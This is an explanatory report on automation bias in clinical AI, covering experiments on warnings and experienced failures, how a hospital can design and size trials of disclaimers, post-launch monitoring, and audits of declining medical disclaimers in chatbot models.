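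*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008), an experiment on industrial automation, directly compared a warning with experience. In it, 24 engineering students in Berlin supervised the simulated life-support system of a spacecraft. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. It gave no reasons, but the students could check its diagnosis against gas flows, tank levels and other readings.

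The researchers told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should check it. For half of them, the aid worked perfectly during training. For the others, it missed two of the ten faults, and they received feedback on how many faults they had found themselves. In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Among students who had only received the warning, 80% failed to notice in time, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses. The groups were small, about a dozen students each, but the difference was statistically significant (p < 0.01).

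Three faults later, the aid missed another one, and this time 22% of the warned group failed to notice, about the same as in the other group. They seem to have learned from a single real failure what they had not learned from the warning.

But practising on missed faults did not help when the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the test. About 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which the aid gave wrong diagnoses during training. Students trained this way checked later diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only received a warning, but they did not monitor the system more closely when the aid was silent. In both experiments, people became more careful only about the function that had failed.

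That selectivity is useful because people who discover one weakness don't necessarily reject everything the system tells them. But neither account reports how often students rejected correct diagnoses, so under-reliance could have increased unnoticed. The extra vigilance also took effort. While the aid reported no fault, students who had experienced misses looked up information about 19 times a minute, compared with 14 for the others.

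An early failure during actual use can have a similar effect. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation* (2010), gave 88 engineering students a similar task and warned all of them to check every diagnosis. For half of them, the first diagnosis was wrong. The aid then gave 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a wrong one at the end. Of the students who had seen the early failure, 4.5% followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with 20.4% of the others, a significant difference.

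| Students who followed the final wrong diagnosis | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| Failure at the start | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Nearly all of the benefit came from the students who met the second failure soon after the first. When the second failure came after 20 correct diagnoses, the two groups differed by only one student. With such small numbers this may be chance, but it could also mean that the lesson fades as a system keeps performing well. Trust partly recovered over the session, but students who had seen the early failure kept checking more of the relevant readings throughout (97% compared with 92%).

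Of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis, five had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. Four of these five could not properly report what the readings had shown. Reichenbach and colleagues call this looking without seeing. Training that only teaches people to open the right screens would not prevent it. A hospital that counts how often doctors open the original scan could also mistake such looking for real checking.

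The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. This is true if "prevent" means "eliminate", because some people in every trained group still made mistakes. But the Berlin experiments show that experiencing the system's failures can make people's mistakes much less common, at least for a few hours.

There is less evidence about what happens later. In a similar simulation, 45 people trained for three and a half hours and took a test a week later. Those who had trained with an aid that missed faults were still very prone to accept wrong diagnoses, so they had not applied the lesson to a different kind of mistake. A program that reads scans can overlook a tumour or mark a harmless spot as cancer, and radiologists who have practised on only one of these mistakes may be no better prepared for the other.

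## Testing a disclaimer or a course before and after it goes into use

A hospital can't learn from experiments on students and crowd workers whether a warning will work on its own staff. It has to test the warning, preferably before launch, and keep checking afterwards, because staff pay less attention over time, suppliers update their models and warnings sometimes disappear. For example, a hospital may have bought a program that reads chest X-rays and shows a heatmap with each result. It wants to know whether a notice about the program's weak spots would reduce over-reliance.

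### Setting up the trial

The participants should be the doctors who will use the program. The hospital shows the notice to a randomly chosen half of them and gives the others the same program, heatmaps and cases without the notice. To test a course, it can train half the staff, test everyone and then train the rest. The staff who are still untrained at the time of the test are the comparison group that the trials in Pakistan lacked. If there are enough staff, a third group should work without the program, so that the hospital can see whether doctors do better with the program and the notice than on their own.

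Showing the notice on a random half of each doctor's X-rays instead requires fewer doctors, but it can understate the effect because a doctor who has just read a warning may stay careful on the next image, which has none. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, show that trials of algorithms have the same problem when they randomise each decision and earlier exposure changes later behaviour. Doctors may also tell colleagues about the warning. Randomising whole departments limits this, but it requires more people.

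Every case needs a known right answer, and the program's advice should be right in some cases and wrong in others. The planted errors should be copied from mistakes the program has made, along with the heatmaps it produced at the time. If the program tends to miss small nodules behind the heart, a planted error in which it labels a collapsed lung as normal would be too easy to catch.

Doctors answer before and after they see the advice, so the hospital can identify cases where their first answer differed from it. Whoever scores the answers should not know which doctors saw the notice. Before the trial starts, the hospital also commits in writing to report both over-reliance and under-reliance.

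It helps to record what happens between the warning and the decision. Blanchard and colleagues recommend measuring scepticism, checking and reliance separately. Most studies in their review measured only reliance directly. If researchers logged whether the doctor enlarged the right part of the X-ray, they could tell whether the notice prompted no check or a check that failed. Satisfaction is a poor substitute for these measures. In one experiment that Blanchard and colleagues describe, people found an AI search tool more satisfying even when it led them to less accurate decisions.

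Confidence is also a poor guide to whether people have caught an error. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, watched 36 people oversee a coding agent that sometimes produced faulty code with no visible sign of failure. Participants who missed these faults were often highly confident, and some had run only generic checks. A log should therefore record whether people ran the specific check that would expose the error, because clicks in general reveal little about this.

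### How many people the trial needs

Suppose doctors without the notice follow 60% of wrong advice in disputed cases, and the hospital wants to be able to detect a fall to 45%. By convention, it tests at the 5% significance level and wants 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size if it is real. The number of decisions it needs is roughly:

**decisions per group = 7.85 × [*p*₁ × (1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂ × (1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²**

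Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates, and 7.85 follows from the chosen power and significance level. With rates of 0.60 and 0.45, each group needs about 170 decisions where the advice is wrong.

This assumes that every decision is independent, but a sceptical doctor tends to reject one wrong output after another. The intraclass correlation measures how alike one person's decisions are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than decisions by different people, and 1 if each person always does the same thing. The hospital adjusts for this by multiplying the number of decisions by 1 + (*m* − 1) × the correlation, where *m* is the number of decisions per person. With three decisions each and a correlation of 0.2, the multiplier is 1.4, so the trial needs about 238 decisions, or 80 people, in each group.

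| Wrong-advice decisions per person | Decisions per group | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 170 | 170 |
| 3 | 238 | 80 |
| 6 | 340 | 57 |
| 12 | 544 | 46 |

Each extra case per person helps less than the one before. With a correlation of 0.2, the trial would need at least 34 people per group, however many cases each person judged.

Only disputed cases count towards these totals. If doctors working unaided make the same mistake as the program on one in four planted errors, each doctor needs to see four planted errors to provide three useful decisions.

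Under-reliance is harder to test. In the earlier example, the AI was right in 80 of 100 disputed cases. If a notice makes people follow wrong advice 15 percentage points less often, it prevents three mistakes. But if it also makes them follow right advice just 3.75 points less often, it causes three mistakes and cancels the benefit. Ruling out a loss that small would take about 2,100 independent decisions per group where the AI is right, even if the notice caused no loss, and few hospitals could manage that.

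Before the hospital can set the size of the trial, it has to decide how much more harm comes from following wrong advice than from rejecting right advice. If it decides on, say, five times as much, the trial becomes feasible. The hospital can then tolerate a loss of up to 18.75 points, and about 84 independent decisions per group are enough to rule out a larger one.

### Reading "no significant difference"

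Many hospitals have far fewer than 160 suitable doctors. Suppose this hospital recruits 40, puts 20 in each group, and gets three useful decisions from each doctor on cases where the AI's advice is wrong. If the notice really cut over-reliance from 60% to 45%, the trial would have only about a 30% chance of detecting the reduction.

If the result is 60% without the notice and 55% with it, the 95% confidence interval, allowing for the same correlation, runs from a fall of 26 points to a rise of 16. Reporting that the notice doesn't work would be wrong, because the data are compatible with both a large benefit and real harm. The small studies of videos and tutorials for radiologists had the same weakness.

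Such results are easier to interpret if the hospital sets a smallest effect of interest beforehand. It might decide that a fall of less than 10 percentage points would not be worth the clutter on the screen. If the whole confidence interval lies below a 10-point benefit, the notice does too little. If the interval includes both zero and 10 points, the trial is inconclusive. With three decisions per person, detecting a 10-point fall from 60% would take about 180 people per group. Hospitals that use the same program could share the cases and pool their results to reach that number.

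Ibrahim and colleagues followed this approach in their experiment on flattering chatbots. They recruited 700 people for each of four groups, about the number needed to detect their smallest effect of interest, 0.15 standard deviations. They would accept that a label had no meaningful influence on participants' judgement only if the whole confidence interval for the improvement was below 0.15. Of their six null results (three labels, two ratings each), two clearly met that standard, one was borderline, and three did not meet it and so remained inconclusive, even with 2,610 people in the experiment.

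### A simulated intensive-care ward

A trial on a laptop also leaves out the nurse, the alarms and the patient. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, included all three by running their study in a simulation suite in London. They asked 38 intensive-care physicians to treat six patients with sepsis, each a mannequin with a working monitor and a paper chart. A researcher played the nurse. The physicians chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, saw an AI's recommendation and chose again. They also said whether they would stop a machine from carrying out the recommendation.

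The researchers wrote all the recommendations themselves. Four were safe and two were unsafe, with extreme doses. The screen also offered four explanations, including the five factors that had supposedly mattered most and the three most influential past cases.

Physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. According to the study's summary, 92% of clinicians rejected unsafe advice, but that figure also counts cases where the physician asked for a senior colleague's opinion. Asking for help is often the right response to doubtful advice, and a trial that records only "accept" and "reject" would miss it.

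The researchers could record eye movements for 19 of the physicians. These physicians looked more at the AI's screen when the advice was unsafe, but no more at the explanations, the chart or the monitor. They seem to have recognised an extreme dose from their own knowledge rather than from the explanations.

In one unsafe case per physician, the nurse tried three times to persuade the physician to allow the AI's unsafe recommendation. Two of the 38 physicians, both junior, did so. Festor and colleagues suggest that a short briefing on the system's benefits, limits and legal position could have prevented this, but they did not test one. They had told all the physicians that the AI had done well on past data and that nobody had yet evaluated it prospectively. This was a kind of general disclaimer, but every physician received it, so the study can't show whether it helped.

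The researchers acknowledge that the physicians were under no time pressure and that subtler errors would have been harder to catch. The 29% is also an imperfect measure of under-reliance, because nobody knows the best dose for each patient and the physicians' own first choices varied widely.

Realistic tests also have less statistical power. The physicians let through 17% of the unsafe recommendations. A hospital would need about 143 physicians in each group to detect a warning that halved this rate, assuming two unsafe cases per physician and the same correlation of 0.2. A sensible compromise is to estimate the warning's effect in a larger screen-based trial, then watch a few dozen people in a simulator to see how colleagues and interruptions change what they do.

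### Rare errors and fading attention

In most trials, the AI is wrong far more often than it is in clinical use. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* describes a similar gap in visual search research. Typical laboratory tasks contain a target half the time, whereas screening mammograms show three or four cancers per 1,000 women.

The rarity of AI errors matters when testing a warning. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* describes an experiment in which researchers slipped known cancer cases into the normal work of a practice of 14 radiologists. None of them reported noticing that a case didn't belong. The practice missed a larger share of these cancers than six of its radiologists did in a laboratory session where cancers were common. The experiment involved no AI, but people are probably also more likely to miss AI errors when those errors are rare.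 A warning that works when a third of the outputs are wrong may be much less effective when only one in 50 is.

A one-hour trial can't show habituation either. Research on computer-security warnings has found that people look at a warning less each time it reappears and, over a few weeks, become more willing to ignore it. Varying its appearance slows the decline but does not stop it. People who are used to ignoring routine notifications may also ignore a new warning that looks like one.

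The evidence from clinics is more mixed. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed three and a half years of records from 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York, whose software reminded them, for example, that a patient was due for a vaccine. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient.

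But Ancker and colleagues found that acceptance of six newly launched reminders did not decline over time, and that clinicians who saw more patients did not accept fewer. They cite another study in which the response to an alert about recruiting patients for a trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Their own data are observational and show only whether clinicians accepted a reminder, not whether they were right to.

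Clinicians may therefore tire of repetition and clutter more than of alerts themselves. This would be a problem for a fixed disclaimer, which appears on every output and, unlike a vaccine reminder, is not specific to the patient being seen.

Trials can measure habituation directly, but few do. Wang and Baiocchi found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice dealt with changes in users' behaviour over time. They propose giving some people the algorithm throughout and others not at all, while the rest start or stop at staggered times. The same design works for a warning. Suppose that in week eight, doctors who have never seen the notice follow 60% of wrong advice, those seeing it for the first time follow 45%, and those who have had it since week one follow 55%. The notice cuts over-reliance by 15 points when it is new, but habituation reduces that effect to 5 points. Comparing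 only the first and last groups would show the 5-point effect but not that habituation had weakened it.

Taking the notice away from some doctors partway through the trial shows whether they learned anything from it. If they keep catching errors without it, the hospital may need to show it only for the first few weeks. But a staggered trial needs more people, so Wang and Baiocchi suggest that a small trial may do better with two fixed groups.

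### Monitoring after launch

Once the program is in use, hospitals can easily count how often doctors override it, but that count doesn't measure how many of the program's errors they catch. Suppose two departments each receive 1,000 results, 50 of them wrong, and doctors in each department override 100. In the first department, they override 40 wrong results and 60 right ones, while in the second they override 5 wrong results and 95 right ones. Both departments have an override rate of 10%, but the first misses 20% of the errors and the second misses 90%.

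The hospital therefore has to split the overrides by whether the program was right, which it often learns only later, from a biopsy or a repeat scan. It should also have experts review a random sample of all results, including those that doctors accepted. If it examines only overrides and complaints, it will miss the program's errors that everybody followed. Doctors on the ward don't record their own answer before seeing the program's, so the count of accepted errors will include mistakes they would have made unaided.

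Such reviews detect only large changes. With an error rate of 5%, experts have to check 1,000 results to find 50 errors. If doctors had followed 30 of those errors, the estimated rate of following them would be 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 46% to 74%.

Planted errors provide more data, and the breast-screening experiment shows that test cases can pass unnoticed in live work. They need strict rules:

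- The hospital never alters the advice on a real patient.
- Each test case comes from a past patient whose diagnosis is certain, and it carries a fictitious record that cannot trigger treatment.
- The software reveals the test as soon as the doctor files a report.
- Staff know that test cases will appear, but not when, and managers do not use the results for discipline.

Staff who expect test cases may be more alert than usual, which makes the test overstate how well they normally catch errors but doesn't harm patients. Telling staff immediately when they miss an error also gives them practice on the system's mistakes, and such practice worked better than a warning in the Berlin experiments.

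An update to the model can make both the trial and the notice out of date. The new version may make different mistakes, so the old planted errors no longer represent it, and a notice about portable X-rays may discourage doctors from using results that have become reliable. After each significant update, the hospital should measure the program's errors again, rewrite the notice and repeat at least a short version of the trial.

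### Checking that the warning is still there

Updates can also remove a warning. For *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) submitted 500 medical questions and 1,500 medical images, three times each, to chatbot models released between 2022 and 2025. They counted a disclaimer only if the answer included a statement that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice.

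| Year of the models' release | Answers to medical questions with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

The starting figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and later years average different mixes of companies. But the rate also fell within OpenAI, from 26.3% for that model to 16.5% for GPT-4 and zero for GPT-4.5. Even in 2022, disclaimers were unevenly distributed, appearing on 80.7% of answers about mental health and 0.3% of those about the safety of medicines.

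For images, Sharma and colleagues report that the share of answers with disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 1.05% figure does not fit their results for individual models. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash added disclaimers to between 26% and 69% of its answers, depending on the type of image, which brings the average for the four 2025 models to about 10%, a much smaller fall than the one reported.

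The result is nearly the opposite when advice to see a doctor also counts. Sharma and colleagues had excluded such advice, but Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) included it in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*. They sent 227 real patients' questions to four models in July 2025. Fewer than 1% of the 908 answers had neither a disclaimer nor a referral, and 97% included advice to consult a professional. Grok 3 gave no disclaimers at all in the stricter audit, but 89% of its answers here included unconditional or urgent advice to see a professional. The two studies also used different questions, and all the patients in this one described undiagnosed symptoms.

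The loss of explicit disclaimers may matter less than it seems, because "see a doctor today" is probably more useful to a patient than "I am not a doctor". Neither phrase helps a clinician much. The audits matter to a hospital mainly because they show that a safeguard inside a supplier's model can change between versions without the hospital doing anything.

How often AI answers include a disclaimer can also depend on the type of question. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, an audit of answers about low back pain, found disclaimers on 82.8% of 250 answers to text questions but on only 28% of 50 answers to questions with images. ChatGPT 5 added one to every answer to a text question and to none of its answers to questions with images.

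A hospital can run its own audit after every update by sending the system a fixed set of text and image cases several times and checking the responses against a definition of a warning written beforehand. It should also check the screens its staff use. Sharma and colleagues and Reis and colleagues both queried the models through programming interfaces, which do not show any fixed warning that an app displays beneath the chat.

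### When to redesign, restrict or withdraw

The hospital should decide before the trial what it will do with each result, because afterwards there will be pressure to keep a program it has paid for.

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| Doctors follow less wrong advice and about as much right advice | Keep the warning and continue monitoring |
| Doctors follow less of both | Limit the warning to outputs that are dangerous to follow when wrong, or remove it |
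| The trial rules out a worthwhile benefit | Redesign: make errors easier to check, or warn only about doubtful cases |
| The benefit fades within weeks | Repeat the training, or show the warning less often |
| Over-reliance stays high for some users or types of case | Restrict the program to other users or cases |
| Doctors with the program and the warning do worse than doctors alone | Withdraw the program for that task |

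When the benefit of an algorithm fades, Wang and Baiocchi suggest regular further training or offering its advice only where it is likely to help. If an algorithm does harm at first but the harm fades with experience, they recommend realistic practice before anyone uses it on real cases, or an interface that is easier to learn. Festor and colleagues suggest a modest restriction, under which junior doctors might use some tools only when they can reach a senior colleague.

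If a trial is inconclusive, the hospital should collect more data and, until it has them, not count the warning as protection. If monitoring turns up a serious error that several doctors have followed, the hospital should suspend the program for that kind of case without waiting for statistical significance, and then investigate.
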